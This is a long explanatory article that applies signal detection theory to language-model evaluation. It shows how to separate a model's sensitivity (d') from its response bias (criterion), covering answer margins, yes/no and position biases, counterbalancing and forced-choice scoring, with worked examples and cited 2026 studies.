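# Signal detection theory for language models: separating what a model knows from how readily it answers

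## Sensitivity, criterion and the language model as observer

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how a person or machine uses imperfect evidence to tell two states apart, such as a tumour and healthy tissue on an X-ray, or a lie and the truth. It describes performance with two numbers. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates the two states, and the criterion is how much evidence the respondent needs before giving a particular answer. Psychologists have relied on this distinction since the 1950s, and in 2026 several papers applied it to language models, the programs behind chat assistants.

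Language models face many decisions of this kind, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is dangerous, or whether a question calls for a web search. A model that gets such questions wrong may be unable to tell the two cases apart, or it may tell them apart quite well but favor one answer so strongly that its answers seldom reflect the difference. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) report only the share of correct answers, which doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

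The theory has its roots in the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, trace the terms "hit" and "false alarm" to that problem. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, gave the problem a general form in which an observer receives a voltage that varies over a fixed time and has to decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, and Spike Tanner applied their ideas to the psychology of perception, according to Acoustics Today (2021). In two vision experiments, Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, found that people tended toward the behaviour that maximises expected gain.

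Signal detection theory introduced to psychology the idea that observers choose their threshold, and can move it when false alarms have worse consequences or signals become more common. Older theories placed a fixed threshold in the senses, so that a faint light either registered or did not.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose the task is to judge statements, with true statements as the signal trials and false ones as the noise trials. The theory treats the respondent's evidence that a statement is true as a single number. This number is higher on average for true statements, but a plausible falsehood can score higher than an odd-sounding truth, so the values for true and false statements form two overlapping bell curves. The respondent answers "true" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion.

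Four outcomes are possible. Answering "true" to a true statement is a hit, and answering "false" to it is a miss. Answering "true" to a false statement is a false alarm, and answering "false" to it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that get the answer "true", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that get it. These two rates determine the others, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

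Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate this with a noise curve centred on 0 and a signal curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and a criterion at 0.5. About 93% of the signal curve (H) and about 31% of the noise curve (F) lie above the criterion. Both rates rise if the respondent lowers the criterion and fall if the respondent raises it, so getting more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time requires curves that overlap less.

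An experimenter usually sees only H and F and has to work backward to the curves. The tool for this is the z-score. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about -1. If 84% of true statements clear the criterion, the average true statement must lie one standard deviation above it. In general z(H) is how far the centre of the signal curve lies above the criterion, and z(F) is the same distance for the noise curve. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion and leaves the distance between the curves, which is the sensitivity:

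d' = z(H) - z(F)

Averaging the two distances gives the height of the midpoint between the curves above the criterion. With the sign reversed, this is the position of the criterion relative to that midpoint:

c = -[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d' of 0 means the respondent cannot tell the two kinds of statement apart. A c of 0 means the respondent doesn't lean toward either answer, a negative c means it is ready to answer "true", and a positive c means it is reluctant to. For the curves that Stanislaw and Todorov draw, d' is 2 and c is -0.5.

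All this assumes that both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, an assumption textbooks call the equal-variance Gaussian model. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) gives the usual justification for the bell shape, which is that evidence varies for many small, independent reasons, and the sum of such influences tends toward a normal curve. A single pair of H and F cannot test the assumption, because the model has two free parameters and is fitted to only two numbers, so it always fits perfectly. If the curves differ in width, d' changes with the criterion even though the overlap stays the same, and confidence ratings are needed to detect this.

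The better argument for the model is its record. Ashby and Wenger write that in thousands of applications, a stronger signal mostly changed d', while new rewards and penalties mostly changed the criterion. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, also reports that sensitivity stayed stable across experiments that shifted people's bias from one condition to the next, but adds that sensitivity estimates from confidence ratings generally do depend somewhat on the rating.

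### Two models with one score

Two hypothetical language models each judge 100 true and 100 false statements. Model A accepts 90 of the true statements and 60 of the false ones. Model B accepts 40 of the true statements and 10 of the false ones. Model A is right 90 + 40 = 130 times out of 200, and model B 40 + 90 = 130 times, so both score 65%.

| | H | F | Share correct | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
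| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | -0.77 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 65% | -0.25 | -1.28 | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| Same d', no bias | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.51 | -0.51 | 1.03 | 0 |

Both models separate true from false equally well and differ only in where they place the threshold. A's is three quarters of a standard deviation below the midpoint, and B's is the same distance above it. With the threshold at the midpoint, each curve would be centred 0.51 standard deviations to the correct side of it, and either model would classify about 70% of true statements and 70% of false ones correctly. Bias therefore lowers each model's accuracy by about five points. A leaderboard that ranked all three rows by accuracy would put the unbiased model first, although its evidence is no better than the others'. A test with only true statements would be more misleading, since A would score 90% and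 B 40%.

Little of this depends on the exact shape of the curves. Kornbrot also describes the psychologist Duncan Luce's version of the theory, which replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, similar in shape but with heavier tails. In that version A and B still tie, and the unbiased model would score 71%.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when to call an external tool and when to do something else, such as answer directly or ask for details. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of example), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.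 On a set of 600 examples, gemma-2-9b called the tool 24% of the time and had a criterion of +0.78, which makes it very similar to model B. Gemma-2-9b should call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often, and more instruction about tools might help neither.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every setting of the criterion. Models A and B are two points on the same curve, and the unbiased model is a third point between them. A model with better evidence would have a different curve, closer to the top left corner, where a model accepts every true statement and no false ones.

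The area under the curve (AUC) measures sensitivity independently of the criterion. It runs from 0.5 at chance to 1 for perfect separation, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement carries more evidence than a randomly chosen false one. Under the equal-variance model, the AUC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d'/√2. For models A and B, the AUC is about 0.77.

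The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because the matching z-score is infinite. This happens often with language models, some of which accept every true statement in a set or refuse no safe request. The standard fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of signal trials and to the number of noise trials, before the rates are computed. Suppose a model accepts all 50 true statements and 20 of 50 false ones. H becomes 50.5/51, or 0.990, and F becomes 20.5/51, or 0.402, which gives a d' of 2.58 and a c of -1.04. Stanislaw and Todorov note that advocates of the correction apply it whether or not any rate is extreme. The correction limits d' to a maximum that depends on the size of the test. A flawless model gets 4.67 with 50 statements of each kind and 6.18 with 500, so very high values of d' partly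 reflect the number of statements in the test.

### Tokens, logits and the answer margin

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks the token. In greedy decoding, the program takes the most probable token without a random draw (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The new token joins the text and the process repeats.

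Suppose a prompt contains a statement and the instruction to answer Yes or No. The answer margin is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Because both probabilities have the same divisor, the margin is also the difference between their logarithms. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally probable, and at a margin of 2 "Yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "No". If one of these two words is the most probable next token, a greedy decoder outputs "Yes" exactly when the margin is above zero. The margin therefore corresponds to the evidence, and zero corresponds to the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) calls this kind of mapping "functional, not literal". The mapping does not imply that a model has sensations.

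A psychologist has to infer the evidence from a person's answers, but a language model's margin can be read directly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used the margin to study whether models can tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The margin was the log-probability of the answer "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the answer options. Laubrock excluded from the statistical comparisons any condition in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two words. The study calculated sensitivity from the area under the ROC curve of the margins, using the formula d' = √2 · z(AUC), and c from the answers that a threshold at zero would give. Even when a model answers "human" to nearly every text, so that H and F provide almost no information, the margins can still show how well it ranks the texts.

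The threshold always lies at zero, so the criterion changes when the margins shift. In units of their own standard deviation, model A's margins centre on +1.28 for true statements and +0.25 for false ones. Subtracting 1.53 from every margin moves the centres to -0.25 and -1.28, which are model B's. This shifts both curves relative to zero but keeps the distance between them the same. Since c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, sliding both curves one way changes c exactly as sliding the threshold the other way would.

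In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that accepts images, pairs of circles that differed in size. The model's margin between the two answers changed nearly linearly with the size difference, so the model was sensitive to size, but the line was shifted toward one answer. On the fitted curve, the model would choose the answer BELOW only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were equal in size, rather than 50%.

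Anything in the prompt can shift the margin, because the model computes its logits from the whole text so far. Laubrock added a sentence saying that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI texts. An ideal observer who believed the sentence would give every text log-odds of "AI" that were higher by ln 16, or 2.77, in the 80% version than in the 20% version. Most of the post-trained models shifted by more than this. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, shifted by less. People behave much like the base models in the experiments that Kornbrot reviews, moving their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. Instructions can have a similar effect, including system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), whose title states its result, treats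 unsafe requests as signal trials and refusal as the "signal" answer.

Training can also shift the margin, and it may change the separation at the same time. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowered d' by 0.34 on average across the model families in Laubrock's authorship task. Dong and colleagues steered a model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, then trained the original model to imitate the steered copy. This shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. A change that adds the same amount to every margin shifts only the criterion, while one that raises the margins of true statements more than those of false ones increases sensitivity.

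With ordinary sampling between the two words, a margin of 2 produces "Yes" in about 88% of runs and "No" in the rest. The sampled answers contain random errors that the margins do not, so d' is lower when calculated from the answers than from the margins.

### Where the noise comes from

An obvious objection is that a language model seems to have no noise for the bell curves to describe. A person who hears the same faint tone twice may hear it differently because the nervous system is noisy, and the bell curves seem to describe that noise. A language model with greedy decoding produces the same logits for the same prompt every time.

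*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a model's computations are not strictly repeatable in practice, because parallel hardware introduces small numerical variations. But these variations are too small to supply the noise that signal detection theory assumes. When Laubrock ran one model on two types of graphics processor, the evidence for any single item differed by at most 0.10, whereas a stated base rate should shift it by 2.77.

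The spread comes from differences between items. The theory already included such differences in the 1950s, when the noise was in the voltage that reached the observer. Stanislaw and Todorov likewise say that some studied words in a memory test seem more familiar than others, and they mention neural noise as another source of variation. A deterministic model has no neural noise, but it still has the variation between items.

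Kumaran and colleagues designed their experiments around this point. For each level of difficulty, they made many images with the same objective evidence that differed only in irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of the shapes. The margins varied from image to image. Within each level of difficulty, answers with larger margins were more often correct, as one would expect if the variation acts like noise in the evidence.

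So d' describes a model on a particular set of items, and a model has no single d'. Adding obscure villages to a test on capital cities will probably lower d' even though the model hasn't changed. Two models can therefore be compared only on the same items. Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding adds no information, so the uncertainty of an estimate has to come from the choice of items. For this reason, Laubrock computed confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related texts. The criterion also depends on the test, because its zero point is the midpoint between that test's two curves. Dong and colleagues built a new benchmark to address this problem. In it, a rule computes how much a tool would help in a described situation (a humidifier in a very dry room, for instance), so that every model is measured on the same scale with the same zero.

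### Knowledge, bias and honesty

In signal detection terms, a model has knowledge about a set of statements to the extent that its evidence separates the true ones from the false ones. Models A and B have equal knowledge. Response bias is any tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the evidence. It includes a high or low standard of proof, as well as a tendency to choose the word "No" or whichever option comes first. The value of c alone is not enough to distinguish between these biases.

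A model is honest when it asserts what its own evidence supports, even if that evidence is misleading and the assertion is false. Asserting a truth against its own evidence is therefore dishonest. This definition leaves out intention, which makes it easier to test, but bias can then look like dishonesty. Model A accepts 60 of every 100 false statements. An unbiased model with the same evidence would accept 30, so half of A's false assertions come from the position of its threshold.

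This definition cannot be tested by comparing a model's answers with its margin, because under greedy decoding the answer always follows the margin and every model would count as honest. A test of honesty needs a second source of evidence, such as a different question format or a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Laubrock's concern is a model that "knows something but says something else", a description that makes sense only if knowledge and answers are measured separately. A low d' in the answers therefore does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but does not express it. A reliably negative d' is easier to interpret. Guessing produces a d' of zero, and under the equal-variance model no shift of the criterion can make d' negative, so something must have reversed the evidence. Ashby and Wenger give two possible causes, deception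 by the participant and a badly suboptimal decision rule.

The questions so far have been Type 1, where the two states are a statement being true and its being false. In a Type 2 question, the two states are the model's own answer being right and its being wrong, and sensitivity is the ability to tell these apart. Cacioli studied a Type 2 question, using trivia questions that a model had answered correctly as signal trials and those it had answered incorrectly as noise trials. The evidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. When Cacioli raised the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, from 0.1 to 2.0, the AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, which means the log-probabilities became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This happened in Llama-3-8B even though its accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over the same range.

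## Yes-no questions and the several biases inside one answer

In a yes-no test of knowledge, a model reads one statement at a time and accepts or rejects it. The test gives d' and c only if it contains both true and false statements, because each rate depends on both quantities. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes this out for a recognition-memory task. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the equations are:

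H = Φ(d'/2 - c)

F = Φ(-d'/2 - c)

A model's score on true statements alone measures neither its knowledge nor its bias. Suppose a test contains only true statements and a model accepts 90% of them. This shows only that d'/2 - c equals 1.28. The model might have a d' of 2.56 and no bias, in which case it would accept only 10% of false statements. Or it might have a d' of 0 and a c of -1.28, in which case it can't tell true from false and would accept 90% of false statements too.

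Changes in a score have the same problem. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) looks at models that apply a user's preferences where they shouldn't. It treats a rise in false alarms with a fall in hits as a sign of lost sensitivity, and a rise in both as a sign of response bias. This is a rule of thumb, since sensitivity and bias can change at the same time. If H rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and F from 0.30 to 0.60, the rule points to response bias, but d' also falls from 1.05 to 0.42.

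Including both signal and noise items doesn't help much if one kind is too easy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to distinguish items they had imagined from items they had perceived. Every model recognised nearly all the imagined items, so the differences in d' came only from false alarms. When H is at its ceiling, harder signal trials are needed to measure how far above the threshold the signal curve lies.

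The true and false items should also differ as little as possible in anything but their truth. If the true statements were about famous places and the false ones about obscure places, a model would get a high d' just by accepting anything familiar. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoided this problem with matched pairs, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun and whether a trolley does. They asked 12 open models 6,600 yes-no questions, half with the correct answer "Yes", and found that all the models leaned moderately toward "No".

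To correct it, they computed the average log-probability of each answer on 100 calibration questions and subtracted these averages from the log-probabilities on all the other questions. This centres the answer margins on zero. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59% to 88%. Before the correction, the model had given the same word in 91% of its answers. Always giving that word would have scored 50%, so 59% means practically all of the other 9% of answers were right. The model could tell the cases apart, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

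A correction made for one situation seldom worked in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. About 10% of transfers succeeded for each of two changes, to another model of the same family and to another prompt format, and 22% succeeded for a change of dataset. So an evaluator can't correct for a model's bias toward "no" by subtracting the same amount from its scores in every situation.

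### Word, position and verdict

The criterion c combines several biases. A model that answers "yes" to the prompt "Is this statement true? Answer yes or no" produces the word "yes", picks the option printed first, and affirms what the question proposed. A bias toward any of these makes c negative.

The printed order of the answer options can account for a large share of the bias. When Laubrock swapped the two options in the authorship task, c moved by 0.78 on average and d' by only 0.16. The shift in c was about two thirds as large as the 1.19 shift from changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, even though only the stated share is relevant to the judgment.

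The three biases call for different remedies. Alternating the order of the options deals with a preference for a position, and using other answer words might deal with a preference for a word. A habit of affirming whatever the question proposes is harder to avoid, because it could appear in any format that puts a proposal to the model, regardless of the answer words.

### Asking the question both ways

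Survey researchers check for such habits by also asking the opposite question. Suppose a model answers "Is X true?" with "yes" in 80% of runs and "Is X false?" with "yes" in 50%. For a consistent respondent, the two rates add up to 100%, because every "yes" to one question goes with a "no" to the other. Here they add up to 130%, so the excess of yes is 30 percentage points.

The same two rates also give an estimate of how far the model endorses X. The model endorsed X in 80% of runs on the first question and in 50% on the second, where endorsing X meant rejecting "false". The balanced endorsement is the average, 65%.

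The excess of yes runs from -1, for a model that always says "no", to +1, for one that always says "yes". In both cases the balanced endorsement is 50% for every statement, whatever the model knows.

### Huang's twenty dilemmas

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) extended this method to separate the word, the position and the verdict. Huang gave ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 20 moral dilemmas taken from research on people, on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one option serves the greater good by doing harm or breaking a rule, and the other keeps to the rule. Most models ran at several reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes for itself before answering. In total, there were 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because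 two veterinary ones drew refusals from some models.

The basic pair of questions was "Do you APPROVE" a course of action and "Do you OPPOSE" it, with every other word the same. Huang asked both with "yes" printed before "no" and with "no" printed before "yes". Call the excess of yes E1 in the first order and E2 in the second. A preference for a printed place helps "yes" in one order and hurts it in the other, while a preference for the word stays the same, so:

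word = (E1 + E2) / 2

position = (E1 - E2) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, with an E1 of -0.91. It said "yes" to fewer than 5% of the questions, whether they asked about approving or opposing. When "no" was printed first, the excess was about -0.48. So -0.70 of the E1 comes from the word and -0.21 from the position, with the model preferring the option printed last.

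In a yes-no question, however, the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict, so this "word" figure could include a preference for the verdict as well as for the word. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, as in "A" for yes and "B" for no, and independently varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order. Huang calls any remaining preference for the letter that stands for yes "verdict attachment". For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, with a 95% interval that includes zero. This suggests that the model strongly favored the word "no" and the option printed last, rather than the negative verdict itself.

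GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its apparent bias was only -0.08, and it would have passed an audit with reversed questions. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, so it chose the letter for yes about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for an even-handed respondent. Its verdict attachment was +0.38 with the numerals 1 and 2, and +0.39 with plus and minus signs.

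These two results are hard to reconcile. If Luna is biased towards affirming, the yes-no questions should have shown it, unless an opposing bias towards the word "no" nearly cancels it. Simple subtraction would put that opposing bias at about -0.45, but the letter prompts also differ in other ways. They require the model to apply an answer code, which can itself affect the results. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* that some older models scored very differently when they had to give an option's text instead of its letter.

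Huang's own follow-up is a bigger problem for the Luna result. It used two fully rewritten questions, one for each course of action, instead of swapping one verb. The table compares the two ways of reversing the question.

| | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, verb swapped | -0.91 | -0.70 | -0.21 | +0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5, question rewritten | -0.96 | -0.85 | -0.11 | -0.07 |
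| GPT-5.6-Luna, verb swapped | -0.08 | -0.03 | -0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, question rewritten | -0.35 | -0.29 | -0.06 | +0.13 |

With rewritten questions, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 across the three sets of labels, and all three intervals include zero. Luna also showed a pull toward "no" of -0.29, where before it had shown almost none. Drift between runs is unlikely to explain these changes, since repeating identical prompts changed Luna's average stance by only about 0.001. The +0.42 seems to depend on the approve/oppose wording as well as on the model. Sonnet 4.5's bias remained large after the rewriting, but its exact size is uncertain because many of its replies did not fit the required format. Only 43% of its yes-no blocks were complete, and its A/B figure with the swapped verb is based on 11 dilemmas.

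All 23 configurations had at least one bias component whose interval excluded zero, and 20 still did under a stricter standard that corrects for the number of comparisons. The directions varied. With yes-no answers, the Gemini models favored the option printed first, and the Claude models with a sizable position preference favored the last.

Reasoning reduced some of these biases. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort nearly lost its position preference but kept its word preference. As Luna reasoned more, its apparent bias hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. A model may not reason even when reasoning is requested. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls.

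### When a small bias means little

An excess of yes near zero can mean that a model has no answer habit, or that the questions were too easy to reveal one. Huang separates these cases with a curve that works much like a criterion shift. A model's stance θ on a dilemma comes from numerical ratings of how acceptable each course of action is, and runs from -1 to +1. The probability of endorsing the greater-good course is then:

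p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. m is how far the answer habit shifts the curve, positive when the habit favors that course and negative when it works against it. s is the width of the transition from rejecting to endorsing. Dong and colleagues describe their tool-use curves similarly, with the slope corresponding to d' and the crossing point to c.

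With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the two probabilities are 73% and 27% on a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), an excess of 0.46. Where its stance is firm (θ = 0.8), they are 99% and 95%, an excess of only 0.04. The habit is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the stance is too far from the threshold for the habit to change many answers.

GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had an m of only -0.03 for the word, with an interval from -0.12 to +0.09. That is fairly good evidence of little word bias. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were near its tipping point, and the fitted curve gives it a considerable pull toward "no". An evaluator who looked only at the averages would miss this pull and call both models robust.

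Huang checked the method by predicting how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The predicted word bias was -0.44 and the observed one -0.49. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20. For position bias, the old average would have been a better predictor than the curve. The fit is therefore more useful for explaining averages than for correcting single answers.

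### Bias without an answer key

Huang's study measures bias but not d', because moral dilemmas have no answer key. Nobody can sort contested dilemmas into signal and noise trials without first settling the moral question. Majority human opinion could serve as the key, but d' would then measure agreement with the majority. Huang reports human choice rates for context but does not score the models against them.

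Bias is measurable anyway because it requires only consistency. Whatever the right answer is, someone who approves of an action shouldn't also oppose it.

A respondent who is torn might honestly say "no" both to approving an action and to opposing it, and the formula would count this as a bias toward "no". Huang gives three reasons to doubt that such neutrality explains the results. When models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of the responses committed to one course of action. The pull toward "no" largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", which neutrality wouldn't explain. And Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both near undecided on almost every dilemma, yet their word biases were -0.70 and -0.03. This evidence makes neutrality an unlikely explanation for most of Sonnet 4.5's bias, although it doesn't show that "approve" and "oppose" are exact opposites. Factual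 questions are less open to this objection, because a clear factual statement is either true or false.

### Do models lean toward "no"?

People in surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for it, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other wordings asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

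On the 3,394 English questions, switching from the neutral to the yes-no wording made all five models answer "no" more often. Answers equivalent to the second option became 31% more common in Llama-3.3-70B and 203% more common in Mistral-Small-24B, and the other three models fell in between. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish. "No" was also frequent under the "disagree" wording in four of the five models, so Braun concluded that in English the models favor the word "no" whatever it means.

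The first finding is solid for these texts and prompts, but the conclusion about the word is doubtful. Under the "disagree" wording, a "no" supports the first option, but Braun compares the number of these answers with the neutral count for the second. The excess of yes avoids this mismatch. For Llama-3.3-70B, Braun's counts give a "yes" rate of 38% for "Do you agree" and 92% for "Do you disagree", an excess of +0.30. Three of the other models have an excess between +0.20 and +0.28, and GPT-4o has one of -0.02. So four of the five models leaned toward "yes" on this pair of wordings. The shift away from the first option may have a different cause. The neutral prompts always named that option first, so a preference for the first-named option would have inflated its neutral count.

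The most extensive evidence for a lean toward "no" comes from Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, who collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models in six languages. The models judged up to 105 short stories about behavior, some acceptable, some contested and some clearly wrong. Each question came in two opposite wordings, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. In all 48 combinations of model and language, the models said "yes" too seldom, on average to 39% of the questions where a consistent respondent would say it to 50%. On the scale of the earlier study this is an excess of -0.22. (The paper halves the figure and reports -0.11.)

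The size of the lean depended on the pairing of model and language. This interaction accounted for 56% of the variance between the combinations, so correcting only for the model or only for the language would not be enough. The direction also varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias toward "yes" in some models and toward "no" in others, including current reasoning models.

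When the models instead chose between two written-out propositions, such as "I support" and "I oppose" what a person did, they picked the second proposition about 55% of the time and the one containing the question's own term about 58% of the time. So the same models tended to avoid the word "yes" but favor the view named in the question. This resembles the gap between word and verdict in Luna, but Huang and colleagues describe it as a lexical echo, and it may come from repeating a word rather than from a tendency to affirm.

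These habits changed the level of the scores more than their order. For a typical combination of model and language, the yes-no answers and freely written sentences correlated at 0.92 across stories. A bias can therefore make a model look harsher without much changing which acts it judges worse.

The study also shows that adding "not" is a poor way to reverse a question, because it changes what "yes" means, and the change depends on the construction. After "Don't you think" that an act was wrong, an English "yes" almost always meant that it was wrong. After questions of the form "Do you not agree", only 22% of the answers followed that pattern, and "yes" mostly confirmed the negative. The opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the model's sentence in 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. A test that reverses its questions by negation would count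 many of these conflicts as bias.

### What counterbalancing removes

Counterbalancing means asking every question in both wordings and both printed orders and averaging the results. This cancels any bias that favors X in one version and works against it equally in another.

| Lean | How to expose it | Effect on the balanced endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Toward a printed position | Swap the order of the options | Cancels |
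| Toward the word "yes" or "no" | Reverse the question, and compare with neutral labels | Cancels |
| Toward affirming what the question proposes | Reverse the question, with neutral labels | Cancels |
| Toward one side of the issue, such as "true" | Use true and false items with an answer key | Remains |

Pooling answers with opposite biases can cancel the biases in the average, but it also lowers the measured d'. Suppose the printed order makes a model answer like model A half of the time (H = 0.90, F = 0.60) and like model B the other half (H = 0.40, F = 0.10). Both have a d' of 1.03. Pooling the answers gives an H of 0.65 and an F of 0.35, and therefore a c of 0 and a d' of 0.77. The pooled c shows no bias, and the pooled d' understates the model's sensitivity. An evaluator should compute d' separately for each version and then average.

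A very strong bias also destroys information. If a model says "no" to every version of every question, its balanced endorsement is 50% for each item, so the answers don't distinguish one item from another. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning came close to this. In Huang's study, the correlation between its balanced yes-no stance and the decisions it wrote in its own words was 0.70, the lowest of 21 configurations, against a median of 0.87. With the reasoning budget, the correlation was 0.91.

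The last row of the table matters most for tests of knowledge. Suppose a model treats 60% of false statements as true, whichever way the question is worded. It says "yes" to "Is X true?" for 60% of them and to "Is X false?" for 40%. The two rates add up to 100%, so the excess of yes is zero and reversing the question reveals no bias. If the model also accepts 90% of true statements in both wordings, its c is -0.77, the same as model A's. We can detect this low threshold on factual statements because we know which ones are false, but on moral dilemmas nobody could tell it from a sincere conviction.

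## Forced choice and what it hides

A tester can keep a low threshold from affecting the score by showing the model a true and a false statement together and asking which is true. A readiness to call statements true favors both options equally. Exam-style benchmarks use the same format, often with four or five options.

### Why the threshold cancels

Let X be the model's evidence for the true statement in a pair and Y its evidence for the false one. Both vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 1, and X is higher than Y by d' on average. The model picks the statement with more evidence, so it is right whenever X - Y is above zero. If a habit or a prompt adds the same amount b to the evidence for every statement, the difference becomes (X + b) - (Y + b), which is still X - Y.

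The average difference is d'. If X and Y are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. Zero then lies d'/√2 standard deviations below the average, which gives:

share correct = Φ(d'/√2)

Models A and B both had a d' of 1.03. They scored 65% on yes-no questions, where an unbiased model with the same evidence would score 70%. In a two-option choice, all three would score Φ(0.73), or 77%, without having learned anything new. For A and B, five points of that 12-point gain come from removing the bias, and the other seven come from having two pieces of evidence for each answer instead of one.

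This 77% is the AUC from the first section. The two are equal whatever the shape of the curves, so *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) estimates human readers' AUC as the share of correct choices they make between pairs of scans.

Scores from the two formats need different conversions to d'. For unbiased answers to single items, d' is 2z(share correct), and a table in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) lists a d' of 1.05 for 70% correct. Applying that formula to a forced-choice score of 77% would give 1.46, which is too high by a factor of √2.

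The √2 rule also assumes that the evidence is the same in both formats. This seems to hold for human vision. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, measured how strong a visual signal had to be for a d' of 1, using yes-no and forced-choice tasks with the same people. The required strength differed between tasks by less than about 12% on average. The assumption is riskier with language models, because the model reads both options in one prompt and either can change how it processes the other.

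### More options

With m options, the correct one has to beat m - 1 distractors (wrong options). Suppose its evidence has the value x. A single distractor falls below x with probability Φ(x), and all of them do with probability Φ(x) raised to the power m - 1. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the formula in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020), written here for curves of equal width:

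share correct = ∫ φ(x - d') Φ(x)^(m-1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The integral has no simple solution for most m, but a computer can evaluate it easily. For a d' of 1.03 it gives:

| Options | Score from guessing | Score with d' = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 3 | 33% | 64% |
| 4 | 25% | 56% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |

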